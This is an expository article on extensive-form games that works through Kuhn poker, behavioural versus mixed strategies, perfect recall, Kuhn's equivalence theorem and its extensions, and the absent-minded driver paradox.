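# Behavioural Strategies, Perfect Recall and Sampling-Based Best Responses in Extensive-Form Games

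## Game trees, information sets and three kinds of strategy

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model in which several players, and sometimes chance, act one after another. Game theorists draw it as a tree in which each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf is an outcome with a payoff for every player. Poker is the standard example, and *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) adds negotiations and auctions. In all three, players see only part of what the others know or do.

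A player in such a game often does best to be unpredictable. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) compares two ways to do this. The player can pick one complete plan at random before play starts and follow it to the end, or make a fresh random choice at every decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for a player who never forgets. The result matters in practice because randomising at each decision takes far fewer numbers to write down, and because the same condition on memory lets a computer work out the best reply to an opponent one decision at a time.

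### The tree of Kuhn poker

Real poker was far too large to analyse by hand in 1950, so Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut it down to three cards and a single bet. Two players each put one chip into the pot, the ante, and draw one card from a deck that holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. (Kuhn numbered the cards 1 to 3.) Player 1 then either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 may check too or bet. Whoever faces a bet either calls, by matching the chip, or folds and loses the ante. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the higher card wins. A hand can therefore run in only five ways:

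| Course of play | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|
| check, check | 1 chip, won or lost by the higher card |
| check, bet, fold | −1 |
| check, bet, call | 2 chips, won or lost by the higher card |
| bet, fold | +1 |
| bet, call | 2 chips, won or lost by the higher card |

Player 2 receives the opposite amount each time, which makes the game zero-sum.

The root of the tree is a chance move, the deal, with six branches of probability 1/6 each. A history is the sequence of moves from the root to a node, such as "player 1 has a Queen, player 2 a Jack; check; bet". A terminal history ends at a leaf. Each deal can be played out in five ways, so there are 30 terminal histories. Each deal also leads to four nodes where a player must act, for a total of 24.

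The players cannot tell all 24 of these histories apart. Player 1, holding a Queen, does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, and so must treat the two histories alike. An information set is a set of histories that the player to move cannot distinguish. The same actions must be available at every history in the set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell them apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets of two histories each, six per player. Player 1 has three for the opening decision, one per card, and three more for the decision after a check and a bet. Player 2 has three after a check and three after a bet. Farina uses B for player 1's opening decision with a Queen, and E for player 1's decision with a Queen after checking and facing a bet. If the dealer showed player 1 the opponent's card, B and E would each split into two sets of one history,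 but the moves and payoffs would stay the same.

### Three ways to write down a strategy

A pure strategy specifies one action at each of a player's information sets. Leyton-Brown and Wright point out in *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games* that this includes decisions that the strategy's own earlier choices rule out. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn counts only 27 for player 1 because he merges plans that never differ in play. A player 1 who bets a Queen at once will never face the later decision at E, so each card has only three distinct plans (bet; check and then fold; check and then call), which gives 3³ = 27. Player 2 acts at most once in a hand, so none of player 2's plans can be merged in this way.

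A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once before play. A player in Kuhn poker has 64 pure strategies, so a mixed strategy has 63 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A behavioural strategy is a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, so the same player needs six free numbers, one per set. With k information sets and two actions at each, a mixed strategy requires 2ᵏ − 1 numbers and a behavioural one requires k. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics cite another of Kuhn's simplified poker games, with 13 information sets. It has 8,192 pure strategies, so a mixed strategy has 8,191 free numbers and a behavioural one has 13. The gap widens with more actions. For m actions at every set, *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) gives up to mᵏ numbers for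 a mixed strategy and m·k for a behavioural one, counting the one redundant probability in each distribution.

The extra numbers allow a mixed strategy to correlate decisions at different information sets. For example, Player 1 could toss a coin before the deal and plan to bet with either a Jack or a King on heads and check with either on tails. A behavioural strategy cannot express this correlation because its random choices at different information sets are independent. In Kuhn poker the correlation has no effect, because Player 1 holds only one card per hand and never acts on both parts of the plan. Deciding independently for each card, and betting half the time, produces the same distribution of play.

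With behavioural strategies, expected payoffs contain products of a player's own choice probabilities. For example, the probability that player 1 checks a Queen and then calls is the probability of checking at B multiplied by the probability of calling at E. Farina notes that these products make the payoff a non-convex function of the strategy, and standard optimisation methods need convexity. The usual remedy is the sequence form, which stores the products directly, with one number for each of the player's own action sequences. The numbers for "check a Queen, then fold" and "check a Queen, then call" must add up to the number for "check a Queen". All the constraints are linear like this one, and the payoff is also linear in each player's numbers.

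### Reach probabilities and perfect recall

Suppose each player has settled on a behavioural strategy, and write σ for the pair, the strategy profile. The reach probability of a history h is the probability that play arrives there. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves along the way, and one can sort the moves by who made them:

π(h) = π₁(h) · π₂(h) · π_c(h)

Here π₁(h) is the product of player 1's action probabilities along h, π₂(h) is the same product for player 2, and π_c(h) is the product for chance. For example, in one hand player 1 has a Queen and player 2 a Jack, player 1 checks, player 2 bluffs and player 1 calls. If player 1 always checks a Queen and then calls a bet with probability 1/3, and player 2 bets a Jack after a check with probability 1/3, then π₁(h) = 1 · 1/3 and π₂(h) = 1/3. The deal has probability 1/6, so the reach probability of this hand is 1/3 ·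 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/54. Player i's expected payoff uᵢ(σ) is the sum, over all terminal histories, of the reach probability times player i's payoff.

The split is useful because changing one player's strategy changes only that player's factor. In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) write π₋ᵢ(h) for the product of all factors except player i's, including chance's. Best-response algorithms rely heavily on this quantity.

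Perfect recall formalises the idea that a player never forgets. Each history h gives player i a list, in order, of the information sets at which i acted on the way to h and the action i took at each. Player i has perfect recall if all histories in the same information set of i give the same list. Strass and the paper on the software library *OpenSpiel* (2019) both define it this way.

In Kuhn poker, the set E contains two histories. Player 1 holds a Queen in both, against a Jack in one and a King in the other, and in each history player 1 checks and player 2 bets. Player 1's only earlier action is the check at B, so both lists are (B, check) and the condition holds at E. The same argument works when player 1 holds the Jack or the King. At the three opening sets, player 1 has not acted yet, so the lists are empty.

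If player 1 forgets the card after checking, the later decisions with a Jack, a Queen and a King merge into one information set. Perfect recall then fails, because the histories in that set carry three different lists: a check at the Jack's opening set, at the Queen's, or at the King's. The list has to name the information sets because the actions alone are the same in all three cases. Farina states the condition for the sequence of actions alone, which, read literally, this game would satisfy. The definition works only if a check with a Jack and a check with a Queen count as different actions. Players who forget, including those who cannot tell whether they have already passed through a decision, need separate treatment.

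### Best responses and the equilibria of Kuhn poker

Fix the strategies of everyone except player i and call them σ₋ᵢ. A best response is a strategy that maximises player i's expected payoff against them, and its value is

bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) = max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ), taken over all strategies σᵢ′ of player i.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so.

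Kuhn found all the equilibria of his game. At seven of the twelve information sets one can set one of the two actions aside as never better than the other: nobody should call with a Jack or fold a King, for instance, and player 1 may as well check every Queen at the start. Five probabilities remain. Player 1 bets a Jack at the start with probability α, calls with a Queen at E with probability β, and bets a King at the start with probability γ. Player 2 must decide how often to bluff with a Jack after a check, and how often to call a bet with a Queen. In equilibrium player 2 does each exactly one third of the time, whereas player 1 may choose any γ between 0 and 1 and then has to set

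α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3.

The thirds come from making the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. At E, player 1 has a Queen and faces a bet. Player 2 always bets a King here and bets a Jack one time in three, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is (1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 1/4. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. If player 2 bluffed more often, player 1 would always call, and if player 2 bluffed less often, player 1 would always fold. Similarly, α = γ/3 makes player 2 indifferent when holding a Queen, because one in four of player 1's opening bets is then a bluff.

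Every member of the family earns player 1 the same amount against player 2's equilibrium strategy. The arithmetic is shortest at γ = 0, where player 1 never bets first, folds every Jack to a bet, calls with every King and calls with one Queen in three:

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Course of play | Average payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
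| Queen | Jack | check; player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | check, bet; player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | check; player 1 calls any bluff | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | both check | +1 |

The six figures add up to −1/3, and each deal has probability 1/6, so the value of the game to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn tentatively attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

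The solution also shows how redundant mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to complete plans, can be. Kuhn needed twelve basic optimal mixed strategies to describe player 1's optimal play, and their combinations form a five-dimensional set. When they are written as behavioural strategies, the single parameter γ describes them all.

### Exploitability, and games too large to enumerate

Most strategies that a computer produces for larger games are only near an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the usual measure of how near they are is exploitability, which is based on what a best response would earn against each player's strategy.

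Suppose player 1 plays the γ = 0 strategy above, while player 2 follows the equilibrium except for never bluffing with a Jack. Player 1's best response is to bet every King and fold a Queen whenever player 2 bets. This earns +1/18 per hand, compared with −1/18 for equilibrium play. Player 2's best response to player 1, who is still playing an equilibrium strategy, also earns 1/18. The two values add up to 1/9 and average 1/18.

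Both of these figures are called exploitability in the literature. Ponsen and colleagues use the sum, b₁(σ₂) + b₂(σ₁). *OpenSpiel* calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. It defines NashConv as the total of what each player gains by switching to a best response. This equals the sum above in a zero-sum game because the players' current payoffs cancel, as *RSD-Poker* (2026) explains. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average, while *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning to play games with hidden information, reports NashConv. Two published results may therefore differ by a factor of two only because they use different definitions. From here on, exploitability means the average, and figures that are sums are labelled as sums.

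An exact calculation of this kind has to account for every history. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ game states in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ in the largest no-limit version then used in computer competitions, too many for any machine to visit one by one. A sampling algorithm can instead estimate expected payoffs by playing out a manageable number of random deals and actions, though the estimate will have some error.

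## Kuhn's theorem on mixed and behavioural strategies

Kuhn showed in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) that if a player in a finite game has perfect recall, then every mixed strategy of that player has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player can do as well by randomising separately for each card as by using any mixed strategy.

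Equivalence here means realisation equivalence, which holds when two strategies give every leaf the same probability whatever strategies the other players use. Payoffs depend only on the leaf reached, so equivalent strategies have the same expected payoff against every opponent. The theorem applies to any player with perfect recall, even if the opponents lack it.

Kuhn's theorem implies that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and players with perfect recall can each replace their mixed strategy with an equivalent behavioural one without changing any payoff. Without perfect recall, a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, observe that nearly all of game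 theory assumes perfect recall partly for this reason.

### From mixed to behavioural

Foo and Schipper also set out the usual textbook proof, which the argument here follows. Player i's mixed strategy μ assigns probability μ(s) to each pure strategy s. A pure strategy allows a history h if, at each of player i's information sets on the way to h, it picks the action that leads towards h. Whether play reaches h also depends on chance and the other players. The total probability that μ assigns to the pure strategies that allow h is denoted w(h).

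Player i draws a plan independently of what the others do, so the probability of reaching h is w(h) · π₋ᵢ(h) under μ and πᵢ(h) · π₋ᵢ(h) under a behavioural strategy. The contribution of chance and the other players, π₋ᵢ(h), is the same in both cases, so it is enough to find a behavioural strategy with πᵢ(h) = w(h) at every history.

Take two histories h and h′ in the same information set I. By perfect recall, both have the same list of player i's earlier information sets and actions. A pure strategy allows either history exactly when it picks the listed actions at the listed sets. So the same pure strategies allow both, and w(h) = w(h′). This is the step of the proof that uses perfect recall. The weight therefore depends only on the information set, and we can write it as w(I).

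Let w(I, a) be the weight of the pure strategies that allow I and choose action a there. The behavioural strategy τ is then

τ(I, a) = w(I, a) / w(I), whenever w(I) > 0.

This is the probability that the plan drawn by player i prescribes a, given that the plan allows I. Every plan that allows I prescribes exactly one action there, so the numerators sum to the denominator and the probabilities at I sum to 1.

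It remains to multiply these fractions along a path. Suppose player i passes through the information sets I₁, I₂, …, I_L on the way to h and takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_L. Between I₁ and I₂ only chance and the others move, so a plan allows I₂ exactly when it allows I₁ and chooses a₁ there. Hence w(I₁, a₁) = w(I₂), and likewise at each later step, until w(I_L, a_L) = w(h). The product becomes

πᵢ(h) = [w(I₂)/w(I₁)] · [w(I₃)/w(I₂)] · … · [w(h)/w(I_L)] = w(h)/w(I₁).

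The product telescopes because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Player i has not acted before I₁, so every plan allows I₁ and w(I₁) = 1. Therefore πᵢ(h) = w(h), as required. If player i never acts on the way to h, both sides equal 1.

The cancellation would work in any game if we computed a separate fraction for every history. But when a player forgets, two histories in the same information set can give different fractions, and the player, who cannot tell the histories apart, cannot follow both.

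### Information sets that the strategy never reaches

If w(I) = 0, the formula gives 0/0, and any distribution over the actions at I can be used instead. Foo and Schipper give each action the same probability. The choice has no effect on play because the player never reaches I. Along any path to I, the weight starts at 1 and ends at 0, so at some earlier information set it drops from a positive number to zero. There the formula assigns probability zero to the action that leads towards I.

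This applies only to information sets that the player's own plans rule out. If player 2 never bets after a check, player 1 never reaches E, the decision with a Queen after a check and a bet. The formula still determines player 1's behaviour at E as long as some of player 1's plans check the Queen. It has to, because equivalence must hold against every opponent, including those who bet.

Equivalent behavioural strategies can differ only at information sets they do not reach. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, prove this for games on graphs, in which the players move a token from state to state forever. Two strategies in these games are equivalent exactly when they prescribe the same probabilities at every history that the first can reach.

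### A Queen in Kuhn poker

Suppose that player 1 chooses between three plans for a Queen:

| Plan for the Queen | Weight | Allows E? |
|---|---|---|
| bet | 1/5 | no |
| check, then call a bet | 1/5 | yes |
| check, then fold to a bet | 3/5 | yes |

Each row represents a group of pure strategies, since a pure strategy also specifies what to do with a Jack and a King. With a Queen, 32 of player 1's 64 pure strategies bet, 16 check and call, and 16 check and fold. The formula uses only the total weight of each group.

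At B, the opening decision with a Queen, player 1 has not acted yet, so w(B) = 1. The behavioural strategy bets with probability 1/5 and checks with probability 4/5. At E the denominator is smaller, because only the last two rows allow it: w(E) = 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5. The probability of a call is

τ(E, call) = (1/5) / (4/5) = 1/4,

and the probability of a fold is 3/4.

We can check the result on the hand in which player 2 holds the Jack, player 1 checks, player 2 bluffs with probability 1/3 and player 1 calls. Under the mixed strategy, this hand has probability 1/6 · 1/5 · 1/3 = 1/90. Under the behavioural strategy, it has probability 1/6 · (4/5 · 1/4) · 1/3, which is also 1/90.

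The weight 1/5 in the table already includes the probability of checking, so it is not the probability of a call at E. Using it as that probability would make Player 1 check and call with probability 4/5 · 1/5 = 4/25 instead of 1/5. The same care is needed when an algorithm averages several behavioural strategies.

### From behavioural to mixed

The reverse conversion is easier. A player with a behavioural strategy τ can make all the random choices before the game, one for each information set, and write the results down as a plan. The plan s then has the probability

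μ(s) = the product, over all of player i's information sets I, of τ(I, s(I)),

where s(I) is the action that s chooses at I. To find the weight of the plans that allow a history h, add up μ(s) over all plans with the right actions at I₁, …, I_L. The choices at all other information sets add up to a factor of 1, which leaves the product of τ(I₁, a₁), …, τ(I_L, a_L). That product is πᵢ(h), so the two strategies are equivalent.

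In the example, the behavioural strategy for the Queen converts back into weights on four plans. "Bet, and call at E" has weight 1/5 · 1/4 = 1/20, and "bet, and fold at E" has 3/20. "Check, then call" has 4/5 · 1/4 = 1/5, and "check, then fold" has 3/5. The first two plans never differ in play and their weights sum to 1/5, so merging them recovers the original table.

This argument requires only that I₁, …, I_L are all different, meaning that the player is not absentminded. The player need not remember anything. If a path meets the same information set twice, a behavioural strategy makes a fresh random choice each time, whereas a written plan has one entry for both visits. Taking an action of probability p on both visits therefore contributes p² under the behavioural strategy but p under a random choice of plan. The condition is also necessary if each information set offers at least two actions,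 because a behavioural strategy that gives every action a positive probability can take different actions on the two visits, and no plan can do that. A player who forgets the card after checking is not absentminded, so that player's behavioural strategies can still be converted into mixed ones.

*On mixed and behavioural strategies* (Aliprantis, Glycopantis and Muir, 2009) discusses games without absentmindedness as a separate class, alongside Kuhn's theorem. It argues by induction on the number of information sets that the player treats behaviourally. Each step of such an induction moves one random choice from before the game to the moment of play.

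Converting a mixed strategy to a behavioural one and back need not return the original. If player 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to bet both the Jack and the King or neither, the round trip gives four plans of weight 1/4, two of which bet only one of the cards, because the behavioural strategy randomises separately for each card.

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, call a mixed strategy "product-mixed" if the player draws the part of the plan for each decision point independently of the other parts. They prove that every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent product-mixed strategy, so such a player never needs to correlate choices in advance.

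### Kuhn's converse

Kuhn also proved that perfect recall is necessary. If every decision in a finite game offers at least two actions, and every mixed strategy of every player has an equivalent behavioural strategy, then all players have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper note that textbooks seldom cover this result. Maschler and colleagues prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, as do Kuhn's lecture notes, published in 2002. But Klaus Ritzberger's textbook of the same year proves both directions.

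The proof builds a mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can match. Suppose that perfect recall fails for some player, though no path meets an information set twice. Then some information set I contains two histories, h and h′, such that the player took action a at an earlier set J on the way to h but not on the way to h′. Pick any action c at I and consider two plans:

- Plan s allows h, and at I it chooses something other than c.
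- Plan s′ allows h′ and chooses c at I. At J it chooses something other than a, so it does not allow h.

Suppose the player tosses a coin to choose between s and s′. The history "h, then c" has probability zero, because s can lead to h but never chooses c, while s′ chooses c but never leads to h. The history "h′, then c" has positive probability if the other players and chance make the moves that lead to h′. An equivalent behavioural strategy would therefore have to give c positive probability at I. It would also have to reach h with positive probability, because s does. But then "h, then c" would have positive probability, a contradiction. The argument also covers absentmindedness if we take I to be the first information set that a path meets twice, with h′ as the first visit and h as the second.

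Both plans require the player to have an alternative action at I and at J, which is why the condition on the number of actions is needed. Suppose chance tosses a coin. On heads, the player's only available action is to press a button, and on tails there is no button. In either case, the player then chooses left or right without knowing how the coin landed. The two histories in this last information set have different lists, one with the button and one without, so perfect recall fails. Yet mixed and behavioural strategies coincide because the player has only one real choice.

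The converse applies only when all of a player's mixed strategies have behavioural equivalents. Even a very forgetful player has some that do, such as pure strategies, which are already behavioural strategies with probabilities 0 and 1.

### Infinitely many actions

Kuhn's proof adds up the weights of finitely many plans, so it does not apply when a player can name any number between 0 and 1. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) illustrates one difficulty with a bargaining game. One side offers a share x between 0 and 1, and the other sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. A pure strategy for the responder is a set A of acceptable offers. If the proposer draws x at random, the chance of a deal is the probability that x falls in A. This probability does not exist for some very irregular sets, so the theory has to restrict the responder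 to measurable sets, which are those that can be assigned a probability.

A mixed strategy for the responder causes a further problem, because it should be a probability distribution over all such sets. Robert Aumann found in the early 1960s that the collection of these sets is too large for any choice of measurable events to make the response depend measurably on the plan and the offer together. Without this joint measurability, one cannot compute the probability of a deal.

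Aumann avoided the problem in 1964 by defining a mixed strategy using a random device instead of a distribution over plans. In the version that Heymann and colleagues adopt, the player draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each decision before the game starts. A measurable rule then turns the numbers and the player's information into an action, so fixing the numbers gives a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, every decision may depend on all of the numbers, while in a behavioural strategy each decision uses only its own number, which makes the random choices independent.

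The conversion formula also fails when, for example, a player draws a bid from a continuous range and has to make another decision later. Each exact bid has probability zero, so w(I) = 0 at every later information set and the formula gives 0/0. Heymann and colleagues replace the fraction with a conditional distribution, which is defined even when the individual conditions have probability zero. They then replace the mixed choices with behavioural ones, one decision at a time, starting with the last.

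Aumann allowed a player to act infinitely often, once at each step of an infinite sequence, but required the order of decisions to be fixed in advance. Heymann and colleagues let the order depend on how the game goes, but allow each player only finitely many decisions.

Heymann and colleagues study games in product form, which have no tree. Such a game is defined by its decision points and by what is known at each one about chance and the other decisions. The order of play, if there is one, follows from this information. In their example of a game without one, three people sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each stretches out either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right, and when two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome, yet the game cannot start, because what each person hears depends on what the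 others do. Heymann and colleagues prove that, if every combination of strategies has exactly one outcome, perfect recall ensures that a player's own decisions have an order in time.

They also prove a converse, again for decisions with at least two actions. If a player cannot distinguish two situations at a decision but knew or did different things before reaching them, some mixed strategy has no equivalent behavioural strategy. For finite games, this is Kuhn's converse.

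### Players with finite memory

Perfect recall is a property of a game's rules, under which players always have access to everything they once knew and did. A computer program may still be unable to store it all. Main and Randour study this problem in infinitely long games, where the record of play grows without limit. They represent a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states that reads the course of play and outputs actions. The machine can randomise when it picks its initial state, outputs an action or updates its memory. Random initialisation corresponds to a mixed strategy, because it picks one deterministic machine at the start, while random outputs correspond to a behavioural strategy.

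The half of Kuhn's theorem that turns behavioural strategies into equivalent mixed ones fails for these machines. Suppose a player chooses between two actions in every round by tossing a coin. This behavioural strategy needs only one memory state, and after n rounds it has produced one of 2ⁿ equally likely sequences. A machine whose only randomness is the choice among k initial states can produce at most k sequences if nobody else moves, so it cannot reproduce the strategy once 2ⁿ exceeds k. Kuhn's theorem still applies to the infinite version of this game, but the equivalent mixed strategy has to choose among infinitely many plans, infinitely many of which would need unlimited memory.

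The other half still holds, but it can require a much larger machine. Main and Randour convert a randomly initialised machine into one with random outputs, using the same quotient as in Kuhn's proof. The new machine tracks which initial states are still compatible with the actions so far, and which memory state each would have reached by now. If the old machine has m memory states and k possible initial states, the construction needs up to (m + 1)ᵏ states, which is about 26 billion for m = k = 10. Main and Randour prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for some strategies.

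Machines that randomise both the initial state and the outputs can implement strategies that machines with random outputs alone cannot. The most powerful class randomises all three parts. One can remove the randomness from the initial state or from the outputs without losing any strategies, but not from both. These results hold with hidden information and with more than two players, so long as the players can see the actions.

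Poker is not affected in principle, because a hand ends after a bounded number of moves and a finite machine can store all of them.

### Players who are unaware of some moves

Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of certain moves. With ordinary hidden information, a poker player does not know which card the opponent holds but knows what the possibilities are. An unaware player has not conceived of some of the possibilities. The model therefore uses several trees. The largest contains every possible move, and the smaller ones describe the game as less aware players see it. At a node of the largest tree, a player's information set may lie in one of the smaller trees.

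Perfect recall still guarantees that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one, but only under an additional condition that Foo and Schipper call nondelusion. This condition requires the histories that a player considers possible to include a counterpart of the actual history, although the player may be unaware of parts of the game.

A mixed strategy may have no equivalent behavioural strategy, even under perfect recall, if a player can have a false memory. Suppose player 1 can go left, middle or right, but player 2 is unaware of "right". In the game as player 2 sees it, player 2 chooses between a and b after "middle", and then between a′ and b′ after b. In reality, "right" leads directly to the choice between a′ and b′, and player 2 then wrongly concludes that player 1 went to the middle and that player 2 has already played b. Let player 2 mix the plans "a and a′" and "b and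 b′" with equal weights. To match this after "middle", a behavioural strategy must choose b half the time and then always b′. After "right", however, the mixed strategy plays a′ half the time, while this behavioural strategy never does.

The converse of Kuhn's theorem fails even with nondelusion. In another of Foo and Schipper's examples, a single player knows of two actions, L and R, although the full game also contains M and m. If the player took M or m, the player would become aware of both but would not know which had occurred, which violates perfect recall. But the player cannot choose an action without being aware of it, so play never reaches that point, and every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. As with the button that the player has to press, the forgetting never affects a choice that the player can make.

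The converse holds again if each player's awareness stays constant along every path and every decision has at least two actions. Foo and Schipper acknowledge that this is a strong restriction, since it excludes players who discover new possibilities during the game. Requiring only that awareness never shrinks is not enough, because the converse fails in the example with M and m even though the player's awareness only grows.

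## The absent-minded driver and other players who forget

Without perfect recall, a mixed strategy may have no behavioural equivalent, and with absentmindedness a behavioural strategy may have no mixed one.

In a game with one player and two decisions, the player picks left or right, forgets which, and picks left or right again. By tossing a fair coin before play to choose between the plans "left, left" and "right, right", the player can follow each plan half the time. No behavioural strategy can produce this distribution. A behavioural strategy chooses left with probability p at the first decision and q at the second. To never produce "left, right", it needs p(1 − q) = 0, so p = 0 or q = 1. But if p = 0, "left, left" never occurs, and if q = 1, "right, right" never occurs.

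A player who is not absentminded needs to randomise only against an opponent who could exploit a predictable plan. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) prove that in a one-player problem without absentmindedness, for any behavioural strategy, some pure strategy earns at least as much. They credit the result to Isbell (1957). Every path passes through an information set at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities there. Moving all the probability to the best action, with the rest of the strategy fixed, therefore cannot lower the payoff. Repeating this at every information set produces a pure strategy.

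### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a behavioural strategy beats every mixed one. A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Both therefore belong to one information set, which a single trip can pass through twice.

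Neither of the driver's two pure strategies leads home. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so a mixed strategy, which averages the two, earns at most 1.

With a behavioural strategy that continues with probability x at each intersection, the expected payoff is

u(x) = 0 · (1 − x) + 4 · x(1 − x) + 1 · x² = 4x − 3x².

The derivative, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin still gives 5/4. Piccione and Rubinstein show that in any tree with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs makes a behavioural strategy better than every pure strategy. Paying 1 at a leaf that requires two different actions at the same information set, and 0 everywhere else, is enough, since no pure strategy can reach that leaf.

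### The dispute over the intersection

The driver's best plan at the bar is to continue at each intersection with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein asked whether this plan is still the best once the driver reaches an intersection.

They begin with a driver who cannot randomise and therefore plans to continue, for a payoff of 1. This plan takes the driver through both intersections, so on reaching one, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, despite having the same preferences as before and having learned nothing, since reaching an intersection was certain.

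Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let λ be the driver's probability of being at the first intersection. If the driver can choose a new x for this intersection and any later one, the expected payoff is

λ(4x − 3x²) + (1 − λ)(4 − 3x),

where 4 − 3x is the payoff from the second intersection onwards. The best x is (7λ − 3)/(6λ), or zero if that is negative, and it equals 2/3 only when λ = 1. But a driver who follows the plan reaches the second intersection only two thirds as often as the first, which gives λ = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The best x is then 1/3. The only strategy that the driver would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9. It makes λ equal to 9/13, and the formula then returns 4/9. Judged from the bar, this strategy earns only 32/27, or about 1.19.

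Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver faces different considerations at the two stages but deny that this is inconsistent. They hold that a driver at one intersection can determine the action only there. The driver knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other intersection, but must take the behaviour there as given. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting here is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1, which is also 8/5, so the driver is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan.

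For a general plan x, the driver's belief is λ = 1/(1 + x), and continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6x)/(1 + x). The numerator is the derivative of the payoff calculated at the bar, so the driver is indifferent at the intersection exactly where that derivative is zero, which explains the agreement. Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out this approach in their original paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that an optimal plan always passes the test.

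Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) did not accept the approach of Aumann and his co-authors as the only reasonable one. Aumann and his co-authors had called control over the other intersection a "mysterious psychic process". In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein argue that it is just as mysterious for a driver to treat a change of action now as no evidence about what the same driver will do in identical circumstances later. Their original paper accepts that committing to the best plan is the right rule for the driver to follow, but they doubt that the standard model of a game tree settles how the driver should reason on the road.

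Piccione and Rubinstein also survey other answers. Itzhak Gilboa replaces the driver with two independent agents, either of whom may come first. Their game has a symmetric equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3, and another in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The second equilibrium earns 2 on average, which a single absentminded driver cannot achieve. Joseph Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first intersection, so λ = 1 and the driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that if a driver can infer from wanting to change the plan that this must be the first intersection, the driver should also draw inferences from not wanting to change it.

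In a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai points out that if the driver cannot randomise, no strategy passes the test proposed by Aumann and his co-authors. A driver who plans to continue would rather exit, because exiting has an expected payoff of 2 and continuing pays 1. A driver who plans to exit must be at the first intersection, and would rather continue and then exit at the second, which pays 4. Dai asks why the driver should not simply remember or recompute the best plan at each intersection and follow it, which would not require a probability of being at the first one.

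#### Beliefs at an information set

The belief λ = 3/5 comes from counting visits. Over many trips, three in five of the driver's visits to an intersection are to the first. An alternative rule gives each whole trip its ordinary probability and divides that probability equally among the visits on the trip. One third of trips end at the first exit and two thirds include both intersections, so λ = 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the best plan no longer passes the test. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls counting visits "generalised thirding" and dividing trips "generalised double halving". The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a forgetful observer, where the rules give the answers 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

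Piccione and Rubinstein show that dividing trips can lose money. Suppose chance picks one of two branches with equal probability, and the player visits an information set once on the first branch and twice on the second. At each visit, someone offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 on the first branch and loses $1 on the second. Dividing trips gives each branch probability 1/2, so the player accepts every time. The player then loses $2 on the second branch, for an average loss of 45 cents. Counting visits gives the first branch probability 1/3, so the player declines.

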